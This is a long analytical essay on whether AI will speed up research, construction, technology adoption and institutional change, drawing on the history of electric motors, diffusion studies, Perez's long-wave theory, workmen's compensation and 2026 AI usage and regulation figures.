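AI has so far shortened the early stages of drug development the most. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib. The company had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months, a step that normally takes several years. Four years later, in June 2025, it published the results of a trial with 71 patients. Over twelve weeks, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air on average, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml.

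This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. The design stage had already become much shorter than the testing that followed. Even if AI made design instantaneous, the whole programme would still take more than four years.

OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. Much of that time is avoidable, because researchers spend it finding hospitals, recruiting patients, getting approvals and analysing data. These tasks can stretch research into years even when no experiment is slow, and AI could help with most of them. Fortune describes similar work at the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two American research organisations, which use AI agents to analyse and label data and to coordinate projects.

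Robots can run many experiments side by side. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which the model GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory, with the aim of lowering the cost of making proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by about 40%. But the six rounds of experiments had to run one after another, because the model needed the results of each round to plan the next.

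Better planning can reduce the number of rounds of experiments a project needs. If each round takes a week, a project that needs twenty rounds takes twenty weeks. A researcher who chooses experiments well enough to need only six rounds would finish in six weeks. To go faster still, researchers would have to find a faster experiment or replace it with a simulation.

Simulation works best where people already know the rules and have good data. Engineers can test a wing on a computer because they understand how air flows. The National Ignition Facility had some of the best simulations in the world but still needed ten more years of experiments than planned. Simulating a human body well enough to replace a clinical trial is much harder. Asimov Press expects AI to fall well short of near-certain predictions without large amounts of high-quality data from people, which researchers would have to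 run more studies to collect.

A tenfold speed-up therefore looks plausible where an experiment takes hours and robots can do it, as in much of chemistry and cell biology. It is much less plausible for drugs that prevent dementia or slow ageing, unless someone finds a reliable early measure of whether they work.

### How fast factories and power stations can go up

New technologies also need factories, and AI needs electricity and chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a new power station or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. Their fastest example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months.

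During the Second World War, the US Army's contractor built the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, in about a year, although nobody had built anything like it before. It started up in September 1944. A reactor at the Vogtle power station in Georgia took more than ten years, from 2013 to 2023, even though engineers by then had decades of experience. Modern reactors have to meet much stricter safety standards, and Vogtle's builders did not have a wartime government behind them. Still, Hanford shows that construction can go much faster than it usually does, as the P-51 fighter also showed for aircraft.

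Builders can go faster still by using what already exists. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. It put the chips in a disused factory and brought in portable gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. This works only while there are empty buildings and spare turbines. A society expanding everything at once would soon have to build those too, and the machines that make them.

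MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if robots did this work. In their example, a set of automated factories can build an equal set in two years, and three-quarters of them are making more factories at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about sixteenfold in a decade. This would be extraordinary for industry, but far slower than the growth they expect in AI research effort, which is at least fivefold a year.

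They think the pace could eventually be much faster. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of five people earning $50,000 each would pay for itself in less than six months. But this calculation uses present wages, which would fall if robots were competing for the same jobs. It also shows only how soon an owner could afford a second robot, which would still have to be built. For the fastest rates they cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week. No factory has come close to copying itself that quickly, and Tesla's ten months in Shanghai depended on thousands of existing suppliers.

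## How long new technologies take to spread

A company can sometimes build a factory in less than a year, but its customers may take decades to adopt what it makes. A few people try a new technology early, most follow within a relatively short period, and the last hold out for years. If we plot the share of people who use the technology against time, the curve usually looks like a stretched S.

### The S-shaped curve

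The economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this kind in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the usual formula, the logistic curve:

Y = δ₁ / (1 + e^(−(δ₂ + δ₃t)))

Y is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t, and δ₁ is the share that eventually will. δ₂ sets how early the curve begins, and δ₃ sets the speed of adoption. Adoption is fastest when half of the eventual users have the technology.

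If everyone eventually adopts and δ₃ is 0.22 a year, the share of adopters takes about 11 years to rise from 1% to 10%, another 20 to reach 90%, and another 11 to reach 99%. The final level is hard to predict from early figures, because at 2% a curve that will stop at 20% looks much like one that will reach 100%.

Economists explain the shape in two main ways. In one, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so it spreads like an infection until few non-users are left. In the other, potential users differ. Large firms with skilled staff may find a machine worthwhile at its first price, and the rest adopt it as the price falls. Competition also matters, since some firms hurry to get ahead of their rivals, while others have less to gain from a machine once their rivals have it.

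### Why people wait

Someone who already owns an older machine may have good reason to keep it. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs its owner $100,000 a year. Of this, $30,000 pays off the building and engine, and $70,000 goes on wages, fuel and repairs. A new electric factory with the same output would cost $90,000 a year, including construction. Anyone building from scratch would choose electricity. But the owner of the steam factory must pay the $30,000 either way, so keeping it costs him another $70,000 a year, while switching would cost another $90,000. He will keep the steam engine until it wears out or the cost of an electric factory falls below $70,000 a year.

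Many technologies also need other investments before they are much use. Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops, and a business that buys computers may have to retrain its staff and reorganise their work. These investments can easily cost more than the technology itself.

Uncertainty gives people another reason to wait, because they can learn from other people's mistakes. Rapid improvement can also delay adoption. A manager who expects a machine to cost half as much in two years may sensibly put off buying it.

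### The electric motor

The best-known study of such a delay is Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, named after the dynamo, or electric generator. David wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), he wrote that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's lamp and the first central power stations as he was from Intel's first microprocessor. David dates the stations in New York and London to 1881, although New York's Pearl Street station supplied its first customers in 1882.

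The horsepower figures in Historical Statistics of the United States show how slowly electric motors spread through American factories.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share of motor power using purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1925 | 73% | 60% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |
| 1939 | 90% | 64% |

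Motors therefore took about 35 years to go from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths of factory power. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) gives 78% for 1929 instead of 82% because it uses a slightly higher figure for total power.

Before factories had electricity, according to Devine, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

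At first, factory owners used electric motors only to replace the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, many factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let a department shut down its machines without stopping the rest. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting.

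Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%, which was a weak reason to replace equipment that still worked.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials needed less carrying back and forth. Without shafts overhead, they could also install travelling cranes. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into its existing building. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same machines, workers and floor space. Those reports came from firms that had chosen electric drive, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

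Unit drive was expensive because each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest work. A factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and one Maine shoe factory used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

The timing suggests that new layouts mattered more than the number of motors. Motors' share of factory power rose by 30 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, while productivity grew slowly. The share rose by another 27 points over the next decade, when productivity growth surged. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the surge to new factories designed for electricity. These could be single-storey and lightly built, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Output per unit of capital fell in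 all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but rose in 15 of them in the 1920s.

Several things had to change before firms would build such factories. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper after 1914–17, investment was strong in the 1920s, and higher wages had made it worth saving labour. Firms also needed people who knew how to design an electric factory, and David points out that architects and engineers had to work out the details separately for many industries and places.

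Some firms benefited well before the gains appeared in national figures. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, collected records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not, although the effects on workers were mixed. A technology can therefore be very valuable to its early users while too few others use it, or use it well, to affect the average.

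### Shorter lags between countries

Electricity took several decades to transform factories in a leading country, and new technologies have often taken longer to reach the rest of the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

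Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Adjusting for income differences, they also measured how intensively countries used each technology after it arrived, for example by the number of telephones or the tonnage of ships.

They estimated the adoption lag and the intensity of use from the shape of each country's adoption curve. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then settles to a steadier rate. If growth is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently, so the bend in the curve gives the lag. The curve's long-run height gives the intensity.

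The table shows some of their results. The last column covers the average country, including Western ones, and takes the Western average as 100%.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
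| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags have fallen everywhere, and fastest outside the West. According to Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach a non-Western one. A technology invented in 1970 took about 12 and 16 years, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 42 years to about 4.

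The individual estimates are rough. Comin and Mestieri could use only 65% of their cases, because the rest gave imprecise results or implied that a country had adopted a technology long before its invention. Even some of the estimates they kept put adoption slightly before invention.

The most recent lags are probably too short, for the same reason as in Frank Lynn's study of how quickly discoveries became products. A technology invented in 1983 cannot have a lag of 40 years in data that end 20 or 25 years later. Countries that started late also have too few years of data for a good estimate, and the internet figure covers only 42 of the 139 countries. This bias cannot explain the whole decline, though, because the telegraph spread much faster than the steamship, and the records for both are long enough to include late adopters.

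Fink and colleagues added six technologies, including solar power and recent mobile networks, and found an average lag of 41 years. Their summary gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but their estimates are only 7 years for 3G networks and 2 for 4G. Both were upgrades to existing mobile networks, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a wholly new technology spreads. The average lag was 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. The electric car figure counts from a 1973 prototype, but people were driving electric cars around 1900, so an earlier starting date would make the lag much longer.

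### Having a technology and using it

As adoption lags converged, the gap widened between how intensively Western and non-Western countries used new technologies. On Comin and Mestieri's trend line, non-Western countries used technologies invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, but used those invented in 1970 only about 26% as intensively. The trend is loose, since the gap is much larger for cars than for personal computers, which are newer, but it held up when Comin and Mestieri changed their assumptions.

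By their own figures, non-Western countries use technologies about 36% as intensively as Western ones. They give 47% when summarising the difference, but that is the average for all countries, including Western ones. Fink and colleagues similarly report 53% for developing economies in their summary, but 44% in an estimate that separates developing from advanced economies.

The average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technology spread account for about three-quarters of that increase. The slow arrival of technology outside the West explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and its less intensive use there explains the divergence in the twentieth.

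Poorer countries may still catch up in any one technology as it ages. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, a rate that would halve them in about 17 years. They also found that the logistic curve does not fit the spread of a technology when the data include how intensively it is used. A household counts as an adopter of electricity when it buys its first light bulb, but it may keep adding appliances for decades.

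Fink and colleagues report that developing economies use 4G networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones, and take this as evidence that developing economies are catching up in digital technology. But the data measure access rather than use, because they count everyone who lives within range of a 4G signal, including people who cannot afford a phone.

Access is still valuable because one technology often makes the next easier to adopt. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies faster if they already had the earlier ones. Education, openness to trade and the type of government also mattered. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could spread much faster than electricity because computers, phones and internet connections were already in place, while electricity needed new power stations and wires.

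### The case that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through the same stages as earlier general-purpose technologies, and see something different slowing it down at each:

- Researchers develop new methods, but they tend to crowd into the same few ideas.
- Companies turn the methods into products, but a model that can do a task may not do it reliably.
- People begin to use the products, but they need time to learn what the products are good for.
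- Organisations and laws adapt, which can take longest, as it did in the factories.

They also argue that use and invention depend on each other. Narayanan says that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now has to learn from doing real work. Self-driving cars, for instance, took decades because they needed experience on some roads to become safe enough to drive on others.

The guide to AI as Normal Technology distinguishes access from use with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doesn't show how many use it, for how long, or for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

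That example also shows how quickly use can change. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to a thinking model automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI removed an obstacle for all its users with one update, whereas factory owners had to rebuild one factory at a time. But the update only changed which model answered people's questions, not how their work was organised.

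Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work that AI can do, so this work is often not what causes delays. They add that people in competitive fields may use the time they save to compete harder. For example, if lawyers on both sides can write twice as many arguments, the case will not necessarily end sooner.

Narayanan cites radiology as an example of a failed forecast. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. American forecasters expect the number of radiologists to keep growing for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists are still better than AI at some particular task. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks that machines can take over one by one.

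The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes:

| Process | Time it takes, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Building up excitement about it | Very little |
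| Going from a well-engineered product to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Reshaping an economy | More than 50 years of continuous large-scale use |

His software example is the Linux operating system, which developers started in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. For hardware, he recalls a 1987 talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's self-driving taxis in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small fraction of the city's cars.

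Brooks's figures are rough rules drawn from his own examples, and they seem too long for some technologies. Electric motors supplied 5% of American factory power in 1899 and 82% in 1929, by which time the productivity surge was over. That is less than 50 years of large-scale use, although electricity took longer to change homes and farms. Linux also spread unusually slowly for software, because its potential users, like the owner of the steam factory, already had systems that worked well and so had reason to wait.

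### Three replies

One reason to expect AI to spread faster is that software costs almost nothing to copy. This matters a great deal, because David attributes the factories' delay mainly to the cost of replacing equipment that still worked. An accountant can start using AI on a computer they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access probably speeds up diffusion, but only slightly, because people's habits and organisations still change slowly. They may underestimate the effect in office work, where new equipment was often a large part of the cost. In building, farming and nursing, AI will need robots before it can do most of the work, and robots spread like other hardware.

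AI could also help to install itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI system can write software to connect itself to a company's records, suggest new procedures and teach the staff. That could relieve the shortage of expertise that David described. People still do a lot of this work, though. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit AI into their business. Even if AI did all the technical work, managers would still have to decide whose jobs to change and who takes responsibility for mistakes.

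The long decline in adoption lags is another reason to expect AI to arrive quickly, but it gives little reason to expect people to use it heavily soon afterwards. If Comin and Mestieri's trend lines continued, a technology invented in 2022 would reach a typical Western country in about eight years and other countries in about nine. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was available in much of the world almost immediately, so AI has already arrived faster than the trend predicts. The same calculation for intensity of use gives non-Western countries only about a fifth of the Western level, though extending either trend this far is risky.

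### AI use in late 2026

American figures for late 2026 show the same difference between access and heavy use. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

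16% is high for a technology that most people first encountered four years ago. Electric motors took more than twenty years from their first use in a factory to reach a similar share of factory power. The comparison favors AI, though, because an employee who asks a chatbot one question a day counts as a daily user, while electric motors had to supply about a sixth of factory power to reach the same percentage.

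AI has had no obvious effect on national productivity so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so there is no sign of acceleration.

A rough calculation shows why this is unsurprising. Narayanan quotes an earlier estimate that people use generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. This implies that each hour of use saves about a quarter of an hour. If 16% of employees now use AI for one hour in an eight-hour day, that is 2% of all working hours, and the gain at the same rate is 0.5%. Newer models probably save more time. But even if each hour of use saved a whole hour, the gain would be only about 2%, spread over the several years people took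 to adopt AI.

Productivity figures can also miss the early benefits of a new technology. Staff produce less while they learn to use AI and reorganise their work, and the benefits come later. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do in 2030.

Revenue, which depends on customers thinking a product is worth paying for, gives a more favourable picture. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Nearly everyone except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic, had expected too little.

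The $100 billion in revenue is a problem for the view that AI is spreading at the usual speed, since businesses and individuals would hardly pay so much for something they rarely used. But it equals only about 0.3% of American output, and many of the customers are in other countries. The revenue could also come mostly from a small number of heavy users, such as software companies, which would fit both the high rate of adoption among computing firms and the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy.

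The spread of electric motors gives a rough range for how quickly daily AI use might grow. Motors took about 23 years to go from 16% of factory power to 82%. At that pace, about four-fifths of American employees would use AI every day by 2050. But AI reached 16% about six times as fast as motors did, and if it kept spreading six times as fast, it would reach the same level around 2030. Heavy use could still come later than either date, because a worker can use AI every day without changing how the work is organised. By the time productivity surged in American factories, electric motors already supplied more than half their power.

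## How laws and organisations lag behind, and when the lag matters

Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they got the full benefit of electric motors. Laws, public agencies and habits often have to change too when a new technology spreads, and they usually change later than the technology. This delay is called institutional lag. It can hold a technology back or leave people unprotected from one that is already spreading.

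### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn described the delay in 1922 and called it cultural lag. He argued that machines, buildings and goods tend to change first, and that the laws, customs and organisations people use to deal with them fit the new conditions badly until they change too.

Ogburn tested the idea on industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools, serious accidents were fairly rare, and an injured worker could sue a careless employer. Machines and railways made accidents common, but from about 1840 the courts gave employers strong defences. An employer could avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, if the worker was partly to blame, or if a fellow worker had caused the injury.

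The eventual remedy was workmen's compensation, which paid injured workers almost automatically, without a lawsuit. Germany had such a system by 1884. American states began passing lasting laws only after 1910, and most industrial states had one by the end of 1915. Ogburn judged that the need arose between 1850 and 1870, so he put the lag at about half a century. Assuming the accident rates of the 1910s applied throughout, he estimated that some 300,000 men died in American industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

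Once the first laws were in force, they spread quickly, from five states at the beginning of 1912 to 42 of the 48 by 1921. Most of the lag therefore came before the first lasting law. The German example was already more than 25 years old by then, so ignorance can't explain the delay. Ogburn points to other obstacles. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and the workers who needed the change had to persuade a society in which other people would bear the cost. Courts also struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York.

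The half-century figure is much less certain than the order of events. Ogburn had no accident statistics for the early years, and he admitted that industry had grown too gradually to give a clear starting date. Counting from 1884, when a working model existed, would cut the lag to about 30 years. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, cultural lag was a popular idea from the 1920s to the 1950s, although critics attacked it as subjective. The criticism has some merit, because deciding when a law should have changed is partly a political judgement.

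### Perez's cycle of crash and adjustment

Ogburn studied lags one at a time. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012), Carlota Perez argues that lags have followed the same pattern in each of five technological revolutions since 1771.

A revolution begins with an installation period of two or three decades. Investors pour money into the new technology, governments mostly stand back, and the gap between rich and poor widens. The boom ends in a crash. During the recession that follows, public anger pushes governments to change the rules. If they succeed, the benefits spread more widely during a deployment period of another two or three decades, which Perez calls a golden age. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) gives antitrust agencies and welfare states as examples of earlier adjustments.

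| Revolution | Start | Crash and recession | Golden age | Years to next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery and canals | 1771 | 1793–97 | British growth of the early 1800s | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom | 46 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe | 33 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom | 63 |
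| Computing and telecommunications | 1971 | 2000–03, then from 2008 | None yet | None yet |

These dates give little support to the argument from shrinking intervals. Someone in 1908 who extrapolated from the first three gaps would have expected the next revolution in about 25 years, but it took 63.

Perez suggests that resistance to President Roosevelt's New Deal helped prolong the slump after 1929, and that Americans accepted a larger role for government only after it had worked closely with industry during the Second World War. The richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income just before the 1929 crash, but about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. Their share had returned to nearly half by 2007.

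In *From long waves to great surges* (2015), Perez calls the dates "inevitably fuzzy" and says the surges have lasted from under 40 years to over 60. She had abandoned the older theory of Kondratiev waves, which are rises and falls in economic growth lasting about 50 years, partly because it treated the booming 1920s as a downswing. Her own scheme follows the spread of technologies instead of growth in output.

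But technologies do not fit neatly into her periods either. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* (2019), calculates that steam engines made up 8% of the value of British plant and machinery in 1830, 11% in 1870 and 13% in 1907. Steam's share was still rising three decades after the age of steel had supposedly replaced the age of steam. Nuvolari concludes that some groups of related technologies last for more than a century, too long to drive 50-year waves. Perez allows for long overlaps between revolutions, which answers part of the objection but makes it harder to say when one revolution ends and the next begins.

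The period since 2000 is a better test, because Perez published her theory in 2002 and it can be checked against events that came later. Roehner (2003), reviewing her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, judged that the world was already in the third of her four phases, which follows the crash. In 2012 Perez thought the economy was ready to swing towards a golden age. In 2025 she told Lebdioui, in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, that such an age "could be what lies ahead".

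By Perez's count, earlier recessions between the two periods lasted from two to thirteen years. The present turning point has lasted 18 years if it began in 2008, or 26 if it began in 2000. Perez attributes its length to how well governments build new institutions. That may be true, but it means no delay could prove the theory wrong.

Louçã (2019), in *As Time Went By*, starts from much the same idea but arrives at different dates. He thinks the world is still in the downswing of a wave that began in the 1940s and turned in 1973–75. He sees free movement of capital, privatisation, insecure work and global markets as the institutional change that is slowly fitting society to the new technology, whereas Perez wants governments to reverse much of this. Louçã wrote a book on long waves with Chris Freeman, who also worked closely with Perez. Because members of the same school disagree about whether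 institutions are adapting, their theory is a poor guide to how long the lag will last.

Gallegati (2019) finds some statistical evidence for long waves in the growth of world output, using several methods and groups of countries. But such waves could have many causes besides slow institutions. Roehner also warns that with only five revolutions to study, a theory with more than five adjustable features can fit them all without being right.

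Carlota Perez considers AI the latest part of the computing revolution. Her website describes it as a third boost, after the start of the revolution in the 1970s and the internet in the 1990s. On this view, institutions are catching up with a technology that is 55 years old, so a golden age could begin soon after governments act. If AI is instead a new revolution, her pattern would put the golden age decades away. The evidence that institutions often adjust late, and after a crisis, is much stronger than the evidence for either date.

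### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call a narrower version of this idea the pacing problem. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) takes its definition from Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The slogan is useful, but nobody can measure laws and inventions on the same scale. For example, the number of transistors on a chip can double in two years without doubling the need for new laws.

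Some laws fall behind because lawmakers assume nothing will change. In 1990 the US Congress set penalties for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied the penalties to the limit then in force. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and a long series of lawsuits followed.

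Other laws survive long after they are widely known to be out of date. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. They soon found that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the law, and Congress did not act until 1996.

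Regulators often have good reason to wait. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* notes that a promising technology may fail, which would waste the work that went into regulating it, and that early rules may be too strict or too weak. But if regulators wait until they understand a technology, people may depend on it so much that it is hard to change. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge.

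Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, recommends using "soft law" for AI, meaning standards, codes of conduct and other commitments that no legislature has to pass. Soft law can change quickly, but companies can usually ignore it. Marchant admits that it is far from perfect but argues that the alternatives are worse.

### Fixed procedures and faster rules

Some of the lag comes from procedures that take the same time however urgent the matter is. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its advisory meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the manufacturer announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may be a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. The rule would explain only about half the wait, and the agency's scientists also needed time to examine the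 data.

The month-long wait for the meeting was a small part of the eleven-month programme. If everything else had gone ten times as fast, the other ten months would have shrunk to one, and the wait would have taken up half of the total. Delays that hardly matter today could therefore become the main obstacle if research speeds up.

Organisations can act much faster when they can change their own rules without a vote in a legislature. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post new papers, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), it called the limit a stopgap response to AI.

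The limit on submissions per person did not reduce the total, at least at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) reports that 42,152 papers arrived in October, a record at the time, probably because the limit does not restrict how many people submit. An institution can respond within weeks and still need several attempts to find a rule that works.

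Utah has tried writing a rule that reduces doctors' oversight in stages. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes a state-approved trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

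Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows, not on fixed dates, so it can keep pace with however quickly people use the system. This is a sensible way around the Collingridge dilemma, since regulators learn about the technology while they can still easily stop it. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. Even if none of them had a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for drugs with dangerous side effects.

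Laws for the largest AI developers have also arrived fairly quickly, but their requirements start at different times. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
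| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar rules, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California and New York passed their laws within a few years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while workmen's compensation took decades. But AI may still change a great deal before the last requirement starts. The Illinois law's audit requirement starts about a year and a half after the law's signing in July 2026. If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, the rate METR has measured, it will grow about 20-fold in that time.

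The audits will still have some use, because auditors will examine the models that exist in 2028. The three laws require companies to publish their own safety frameworks, which they can update, so the laws should stay relevant longer than penalties tied to a single ozone limit. Reporting deadlines are harder to adapt. If technology moved ten times as fast, as much would change within a 72-hour deadline as changes in a month now.

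### Slower technology or less protection

Institutional lag slows a technology mainly when an institution has to act before the technology can be used. A company needs the FDA's permission before it sells a drug, so a slow regulator delays the drug. A factory owner in 1870 needed nobody's permission to install a dangerous machine. The lack of workers' compensation laws therefore did not slow industrialisation, but it left injured workers and their families to bear the losses.

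People who develop or use AI need prior approval for some changes but not others. Hospitals, airlines and banks often need approval before they change how they work, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will transform such fields slowly. But a developer in Illinois will not have to wait for the first audit before it trains a better model. Slow institutions are therefore evidence against rapid change only where people need permission, and elsewhere they suggest that change will come before the rules.

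MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly about the lack of preparation, since in their view speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down institutions. If technology moved ten times as fast, a legislature that takes five years to respond to a new product would be as far behind as one that takes 50 years today.

They illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. At ten times the speed, its 13 days would become 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

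The example is good evidence that people make worse decisions when they have less time, but weaker evidence about what faster invention would do, because inventing things ten times as fast does not make ships sail or diplomats talk ten times as fast. More likely, governments would have to deal with more new weapons and disputes in the same number of years, with the same few people. Individual crises would become shorter only if the new technologies acted faster, as automated attacks might.

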